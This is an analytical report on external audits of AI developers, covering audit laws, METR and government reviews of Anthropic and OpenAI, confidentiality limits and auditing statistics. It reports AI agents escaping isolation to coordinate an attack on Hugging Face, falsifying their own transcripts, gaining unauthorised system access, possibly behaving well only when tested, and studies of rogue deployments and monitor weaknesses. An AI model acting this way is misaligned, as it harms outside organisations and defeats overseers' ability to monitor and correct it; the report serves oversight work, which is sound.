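| Local Law 144 | Employers decide whether their tools are covered | The city agency missed most of the suspected violations | Outsiders can't see how recruiters use the scores |
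| Digital Services Act | No benchmark for systemic risks; platforms may refuse recommendations | Fines came from separate investigations | Auditors cite evidence that only regulators hold |
| Gender Shades | No mandate | None | Ordinary customer access was enough |

In Facebook's case, the wording of the audit requirement needed fixing first. A tougher FTC could have done little with PwC's reports, because they contained no findings to act on. Better access alone might not have helped either, since PwC had no duty to look beyond the controls that managers had listed. New York also needs to change the wording of its law. With better enforcement, the city will catch employers that publish defective audits, but those that publish nothing can still argue that the law doesn't cover them. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and how, since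 a false declaration is easier to punish than a failure to publish an audit.

The European law is much better worded on who needs an audit and what happens to the full report. Its worst weakness in practice is the disclaimers, which seem to be a problem of enforcement and access. The Commission could state that auditors must report their findings even while an investigation is open, or share some of its evidence with them in confidence. Either would be quicker than amending the Act. Agreeing on benchmarks for systemic risk will take longer, and until then most auditors will probably keep checking documents.

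The same disclaimers could appear in audits of AI developers, because some developers already face lawsuits and government investigations. An auditor who followed the European guidance might say nothing about the disputed practices. To prevent this, a law could require the auditor to report the facts it established and the tests it ran, even if it leaves a court to decide whether the developer broke the law.

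## What have the reviews that AI developers invited found and changed?

Invited reviews have led AI developers to fix security weaknesses, improve some of their tests and revise their risk reports. The security fixes are the easiest to trace, because testers reported a specific fault and the company repaired it, in one case within a business day. There is little public evidence that a review has changed a decision to build or release a model. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026 and agreed each time that the risk was low, although it often criticised the reports' reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI now let outside assessors work inside their companies, but OpenAI's terms are narrower than its chief executive promised.

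### Faults that testers found and companies fixed

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit them and learned otherwise only after further analysis, so a shorter test might have dismissed them. OpenAI fixed both within one business day.

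Between May and August 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week. AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. By the end, according to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. This is better evidence than most reviews provide, because the people who found the faults also tested the repairs. AISI could work quickly because it had non-public tools and details of the safeguards. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits both companies with providing them.

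Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar process, in which government testers found weaknesses in the software that Anthropic uses to detect misuse, before and after it released the models. Anthropic patched some of them, and after one discovery it redesigned the safeguard instead of repairing only that fault. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also attributes security improvements at both companies to CAISI's work.

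The tests fairly clearly caused these changes, but it is unclear how much safer the products became. The companies chose which examples to publish, and neither gave a full count of fixed and unfixed weaknesses. Developers also need this kind of testing repeatedly. Early the next year, AISI got past the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex in only about ten hours.

METR has tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they also found several weaknesses. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards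 it actually uses, but they had not verified this. Some doubt is reasonable because the buyers' records on Bangladeshi factories often proved wrong.

### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

The best-documented response to a review concerns gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI retrained the model as a malicious user might, to see whether it would reach the "High" level of dangerous capability in the company's safety framework. METR reviewed the method of these experiments and made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as urgent.

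OpenAI told METR which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight because it considered one only partly addressed. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted five of the six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. For example, OpenAI repeated a biology test in corrected form after an earlier version had overestimated what models could do. It also published data that helped show whether a model had failed a task or refused to try.

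OpenAI did not fully adopt one of the urgent recommendations, which was to publish clear criteria for rating a model High. It first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biological and chemical risks in advance, but it did not share them. The rating determines which safeguards the company must apply, so an outsider who doesn't know the threshold can check that OpenAI ran a test properly, but not whether the result should have led to stricter safeguards.

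We can trace these changes unusually well because METR listed its requests and OpenAI answered them one by one. Other outside reviewers saw the same material and made their own suggestions, so they may deserve some of the credit. OpenAI had also limited the review to recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, so a serious flaw that took two months to fix would have been out of scope. Whether OpenAI should release the model was also out of scope. The review improved the evidence available to the people making that decision, but nobody has shown that it affected their decision.

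### Five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later have under its safety framework, and released METR's review alongside it.

That pilot covered the risk that the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR's requests for more evidence, made in writing and in conversation, led to several revisions of both the report and the review. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims "instinctively", without writing out any reasoning that Anthropic's tests would catch. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low. It also recommended better tracking of incidents and more tests. Because the two organisations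 revised their texts together, the final report alone doesn't show how much METR influenced it.

In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and made its influence easier to see by publishing two reviews. The first covered the version METR originally received, dated February 11, and the second covered a March 3 revision, which METR expected the public text to resemble. Its main concern was that Opus 4.6 might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and thought there might be more.

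METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. METR did not think the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

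METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests showed the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research. It had used a similar argument in March, when it wrote that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers don't have this kind of evidence for a model that is unreleased or used only by the company's own staff, so they would have much less to rely on if the developer's argument were weak.

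In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against human intentions) from "very low" to "low". The Japanese technology site ITmedia attributes this to the models' behavior in tests, which included deceiving people to reach a goal. METR's earlier criticism may have made Anthropic more cautious, but there is no public evidence that it did.

METR then reviewed two parts of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight, since they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but asked for only minor changes. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

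The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on far more information than the first. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research.

METR based this on a separate study of Anthropic, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR held about 15 interviews with key staff and saw internal test scores, staff surveys and records of computing use. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.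 It attributed most of this acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, with considerable uncertainty.

The study filled much of the gap that METR had criticised in May, although it is unclear whether the criticism led to the study. Its most visible effect so far has been on outsiders, many of whom now expect powerful AI sooner, according to Mowshowitz. But they had to rely heavily on METR's word, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

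### A discovery before the review began

Preparing for a reviewer can also uncover problems. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff collecting material to share with METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

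Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

METR had not yet found anything, but without the planned review Anthropic would probably have discovered the fourth incident later, or perhaps never. Some hospitals likewise made their biggest changes while assessing themselves before an inspection. This benefit depends on how much the company has to hand over. If METR had asked only for a summary of the three known incidents, Anthropic's staff would have had no reason to go back through the transcripts.

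### One report on four developers

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission.

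METR examined whether the agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment, and an opportunity to get past the companies' safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

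METR's executive summary does not mention any changes the four companies made in response. Each received a private report, so they may have acted on findings that outsiders never saw. The public report put little pressure on any one company, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The face-analysis audits suggested that companies respond more to being named than to criticism of their industry. If AI developers respond the same way, a report that does not single out the weakest of the four gives that company little reason to improve.

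METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected both the terms of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It also said it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and its candour is a reason to believe them. But the absence of criticism of a particular company does not mean that METR found nothing to criticise.

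### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI have set up longer programmes for embedded evaluators. CNA reports that Anthropic announced three levels of access in October 2026. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. The third level adds access similar to an employee's, and only METR has it.

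METR's six embedded staff can use roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae reports that employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic designs its models. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it generally tries to share design details too, after an internal review, when an assessment requires them.

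OpenAI instead gave each of its four assessors a separate task. The table compares the published terms, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessor | Staff and duration | What it examines | Whom it may interview | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, since October 2026 | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff in general, except on excluded subjects | Its own findings; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
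| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest others | Two reports, after any redactions; special rule for what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Unclear | Findings, after any redactions |
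| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | Findings, but not results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The inner workings of models during training | Unclear | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo can publish information from its conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records and publish what it found. If the records were missing or Apollo couldn't access them, it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could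 not publish the account, but it could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken or malicious rumours, and an assessor should try to confirm a serious claim anyway. But it also lets the company decide whether to confirm evidence against itself. A public refusal would somewhat embarrass OpenAI, though readers might not know whether it concerned a minor detail or a major failure.

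OpenAI also restricts which employees may speak to Apollo. If someone not on the approved list contacts the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about a manager might well keep quiet because of this rule. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

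### Progress, but less than promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Many researchers think the November agreements fall well short of that. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Assessors who can't read ordinary staff discussions have to know what to ask for, so they are less likely to discover a problem nobody has mentioned to them.

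Tomek Korbak, one of the safety employees OpenAI fired in October, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points out that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first task was narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

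OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list and can seek official statements about what they have learned informally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's argument that deep access lets assessors find failures its own staff had not anticipated. That is plausible, given what outsiders found in its monitoring system over the summer.

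Mowshowitz considers all four assessors good choices and their subjects worth studying, but he doesn't think the terms meet Altman's promise. He also notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This seems to be the most important gap. Apollo's work could reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models without settling a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, which was about whether the company had followed its own framework.

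Still, the terms have improved. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's account of the gpt-oss review before publication, and had METR remove a reference to a confidential draft. After the monitoring exercise in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, but Apollo will be able to explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic has gone further by giving up its veto over METR's embedded team. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told Global Security Mag that this was exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

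It is too early to know how well Anthropic's new terms work. METR had a high level of access for its November study, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. A better test will be the first critical report that METR publishes under the October terms, particularly if it concerns a decision by Anthropic's managers and not only a model's behaviour.

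### What willing companies can't tell us

All the company-specific reviews and embedded exercises on METR's public list from October 2025 to November 2026 took place at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta took part in the Frontier Risk Report, which did not compare them with other companies. The record comes mostly from two companies that agreed to be examined, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

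Suppose four of ten AI developers agree to be reviewed, and the reviews correctly find that each has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. If the other six carry the same risk, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a disaster that year is about 1%. If the other six each have a 2% chance, it is about 12%. The four reviews would be the same in both cases, so even accurate reviews of willing companies could leave the public with little idea of the total risk.

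A company can also allow outside testing on some occasions and refuse it on others. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. Weeks earlier, AISI had reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its tests of their ability to attack computer systems, and 17 of those involved the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic may have declined for an unrelated reason, such as the new model being available only to selected American organisations, although AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction.

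Neither side has said that their cooperation is over, and AISI could still test the model later. But the agreement was voluntary, so AISI could not insist on a test, and it missed the period before release when its findings could have changed the safeguards. Its work with both companies in 2025 had been most useful at that stage.

The reviews so far have also been fairly easy for the companies to accept. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and suggested that the company may have missed one of its own warning signs, but it has never concluded that the overall risk was too high. Nobody knows whether a company would keep inviting reviewers after a conclusion like that, especially if a competitor was about to release a better model.

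## What does commercial confidentiality stop an audit from establishing?

Confidentiality weakens an audit's reassuring conclusions most. An auditor who sees only records that the developer selected can still find real faults, but finding none is weak evidence about the other records. A developer can keep secrets from an auditor by limiting the questions, the evidence or the tests, and from the public by limiting what the auditor publishes. All four limits applied when METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026. The investigators established a great deal about what the agents had done, but they could not say whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because the agreed terms excluded that question.

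### Four limits and what each one weakens

Suppose a developer claims that its AI agents have never tried to switch off the software that monitors them, and an auditor sets out to check.

A developer might agree to an audit of only its code-writing agents during May. Even an auditor who made no mistakes would then learn nothing about June or about agents that do research. Limits on what the auditor can ask weaken conclusions about the company as a whole. Readers can easily miss this, because a clean result is shorter and easier to repeat than a list of what the auditor didn't examine.

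The developer might also show the auditor only some of the records from May. A single attempt to switch off the monitor in those records would disprove the claim, however the developer had chosen them. But finding none would not confirm it, because there might be attempts in the records the auditor never saw. Limits on the evidence therefore weaken any conclusion that something did not happen, or happened only rarely.

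Even a complete set of records shows only what the agents did in the situations they met. The auditor would have to run the agents to find out what they would do with a harder task, or when they believed nobody was watching. Limits on tests therefore weaken the auditor's predictions. They also weaken explanations, since the surest way to find the cause of a behaviour is to change one thing and see whether the behaviour changes.

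Limits on publication weaken what readers can conclude from an audit, though they don't affect what the auditor knows. If the auditor writes that the risk is low and the developer removes the supporting evidence from the published report, readers have to take the auditor's word for it. They also have to trust that the auditor objected whenever the developer removed something important.

### What 300 clean records prove

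The difference between records that an auditor draws at random and records that a company chooses can be put in numbers. Suppose an auditor draws 300 records at random from a very large collection and finds no problem in any of them. If a share *p* of all the records had a problem, the probability of this result would be:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would have had about a 5% chance of finding nothing. At 2%, the chance would have been about 0.2%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is three divided by the number of clean records.

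Now suppose the company picks the 300 records. If 5,000 of its 100,000 records have a problem, it can still choose all 300 from the 95,000 clean ones. The auditor would see the same result as before, whether the true rate was 5% or 50%. The calculation fails because it relies on every record having had the same chance of selection, so the auditor can conclude only that those 300 records are clean.

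This can happen even if the company is honest. Its staff might choose records short enough to read, or search for words they associate with trouble and miss trouble that agents described in other words.

Random selection works only if the auditor draws from a complete list and recognises problems when they appear. If the auditor notices only half of the problems, 300 apparently clean records put the true rate below about 2%, not 1%. Even a rate below 1% may not be reassuring, because a developer that runs 30,000 agents could have nearly 300 misbehaving ones. A sample of this size is also almost useless for detecting the rarest events. Anthropic found four serious incidents among 481 million transcripts, and an auditor who had drawn 300 of those transcripts at random would almost certainly have found none.

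### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher to investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only external investigation of the breach, and notes that California's SB 53 did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

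*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of an investigation at OpenAI in unusual detail. OpenAI at first offered the investigators two days on its premises, but they eventually spent six days there over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the models had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for incidents of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

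The agreement excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. A regulator can therefore learn a lot from the report about how these agents worked together, but not whether OpenAI could safely run its next model on the same test.

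OpenAI also set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise its own systems after July 13. Both were out of scope. OpenAI said it chose the dates because a model first gained administrator access on June 26 to the software the agents later used for messages, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on July 13. The transcripts supported the end date, but the investigators were not there to check the start date.

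### How the evidence grew

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. On the first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They asked for more and received about 200 others, along with the full contents of the main message board, which arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had found the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

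The investigators then used the board to check how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of them. The sample was too small to give a precise share, but it suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

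Wijk and colleagues had listed this gap as a limitation in the draft they sent to OpenAI on August 7. OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a single, simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their collection. The same kind of calculation as before shows, with 95% confidence, that less than about 5% of all messages could not be traced to the collection. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators thought they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

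The additional data changed the investigators' understanding of the attack. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in a project, when it was part of the name of a leading coordinator among the agents. They also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show different commands from the ones they had run. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small tests. A report based on only the first two visits would have described the same attack but explained much less about how the agents had organised it.

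This is encouraging because OpenAI provided more data after outsiders showed that the first selection was incomplete, but it had no obligation to do so. On August 3, the investigators had proposed a broader set of data and offered to continue without it if they could describe the limitation. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying that the full set would take much longer to assemble. If OpenAI had then provided no more data, the public would have received an honest report based on about a third of the evidence.

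The investigators still relied on company attestations, formal statements that something is true, for some facts. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. They also relied on OpenAI's statement that the main model in the attack was a research model never meant for release.

That model made up about 95% of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not run it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another company, so the restriction may have had little to do with commercial secrecy, but it still limited the conclusions. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and impossible tasks seemed to push agents towards cheating. The investigators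 could not run the obvious experiment of giving the same model only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated, so they had to infer the test's influence from what the agents had written.

Other weaknesses came from the amount of material. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the other model in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that these agents made mistakes and often described the attackers too charitably, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. More time would have helped with these problems more than less confidentiality.

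### What OpenAI removed from the report

OpenAI allowed the investigators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could redact any other non-public information. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers can't verify this, but it is much more useful than no statement, because the investigators would have been lying if they knew it was false.

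The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. A paraphrase is weaker evidence because readers can't tell whether an agent said to have "worried" about its actions used any such word. One passage left out of the thirty concerned whether an agent thought its method of faking a transcript would work. The investigators were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it, so readers have only their brief impression of it.

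OpenAI also removed some details about how the main model had been trained and used, and about the technical resets that the agents had tried to predict and trigger. The investigators did not think the reset details mattered for understanding the incident. The training details may matter more, because they could help explain why the agents behaved as they did, although the agreement had already excluded that question.

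The investigators could consult the data only on the company's premises, but they did much of their writing elsewhere, between visits and after the last one. They admit that they lost track of which agent wrote one quoted passage and are unsure whether another agent carried out a risky experiment it had agreed to. These are small points in a long report, but an auditor normally keeps the working papers so that someone else can check them.

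OpenAI redacted the text and also commented on it, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the comments. They admit that they worried about deterring future invitations and that this also affected the drafting, but nothing in the report suggests that they softened a factual claim. Readers should trust the report's factual claims more than its emphasis, such as how prominently it treats OpenAI's cooperation compared with the questions OpenAI would not allow.

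### Can data and computing power replace access?

Developers are most reluctant to let auditors see inside their models. Researchers can test how much an auditor loses without that access by running an auditing game, in which they give a model a hidden objective and ask outsiders to discover it. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of a 2025 game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found the objective, but a team with only black-box access did not.

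The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't establish which part of the access mattered. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, and the training data alone might have been enough. With so few teams, differences in skill could also explain part of the result. The teams also had an easier task than auditors of a commercial model, because they knew researchers had given the model a secret to find, while a commercial model may have no hidden objective.

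Goyal and colleagues tested the question more systematically. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied each probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries it learned from, and its size, which served as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the model's confidence and then its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer.

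In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. In the manipulation task, it had to detect when a dishonest developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different one. In the lie-detection task, it had to detect lies in a language model's replies. For the last two tasks, the researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

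| Task | Models audited | Effect of seeing more of the model | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Average error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Average error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough |
| Manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | No help if the probe sees only answers; otherwise helps up to about 100 queries per model |
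| Lies | Four language models | One hidden layer adds 0.13 to the score on average; further layers add almost nothing | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

An auditor checking for unequal treatment could therefore accept a developer's refusal to open up its model and ask for more queries instead, because this kind of unfairness is a property of the model's answers. But an auditor who saw only the answers could not have detected manipulation, however much data or computing power it had, because the dishonest developer had chosen answers that looked plausible.

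Lie detection was in between. With 3,000 example transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.92, and with both the layer and all the transcripts, 0.98. A developer could offer an auditor much more data in place of access, but the auditor would still be slightly worse off. How well data replaced access also varied between models. A probe that read only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral, so a rule about necessary access based on tests of one model could be wrong for another.

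The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made them slightly worse on these unseen kinds, perhaps because they had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Deeper access also made them slightly worse for one kind of lie. An auditor of a frontier model would probably have to detect unseen kinds too, since nobody can supply thousands of labelled examples of an undiscovered deception.

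These numbers should not be applied directly to frontier developers. The models in the first two tasks were tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the language models had up to 72 billion parameters and came from public collections. Most of the lies were false answers to simple true-or-false questions, which the models gave because the researchers had told them to deceive. Better methods might also get more from the same resources. The experiments do show that the access an auditor needs depends on the question, and that more data from a developer can help a lot with some questions and not at all with others.

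They also did not test the kinds of access that an investigation of a company's conduct needs, such as access to internal documents or logs. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR has said that outsiders running experiments on unreleased models should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This would include the training code and the company's simulation tools.

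### Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

Even with ideal access, an evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers may use their work in research publications if OpenAI approves the text in writing, and they need its advance written permission to reveal any confidential information. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the testers create or discover by using those models.

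If a tester finds that an unreleased model gives dangerous instructions in 40% of attempts, these terms make that figure OpenAI's confidential information, even though the tester designed and ran the test. The clause covers only models that are not public on the proposed publication date, so it matters less once OpenAI releases the model. But a company may use a model internally for a long time without ever releasing it, as OpenAI did with the one that attacked Hugging Face. Another excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then a warning about an AI model is mostly out of date.

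The excerpted clauses also make the contract's terms confidential, so without OpenAI's agreement, a tester may be unable to tell readers what the contract stopped it from saying. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts, tries to enable publication, and never makes payment depend on the results. It also published the excerpts, which let readers see terms that its testers might not have been free to disclose.

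In practice, developers have restricted publication less than their contracts would allow. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. He said that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to review and approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. A legal team can reasonably check for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's image, should approve an evaluator's report.

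Auditors can also reduce the harm from confidentiality by telling readers which conclusions depend on non-public evidence. When METR re-examined Anthropic's claims about automated research, it had read five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where this evidence influenced its conclusions. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they could tell which conclusions they had to take on trust.

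In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised more freedom for the evaluators who would work inside them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters said both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Another account suggested that Anthropic's position towards some evaluators had changed by October 8.

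Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed parts of this description. Anthropic said it did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators until they had learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

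The replies partly confirm the report, because Anthropic acknowledged a right to approve newcomers' reports and OpenAI acknowledged a right to redact. Anthropic soon wrote the distinction between newcomers and other evaluators into its tiers of access. This weakens independence, because an evaluator must publish reports that Anthropic approves before it is free to criticise Anthropic. An evaluator that was harsh from the start might never reach the higher tiers, and outsiders would not know why.

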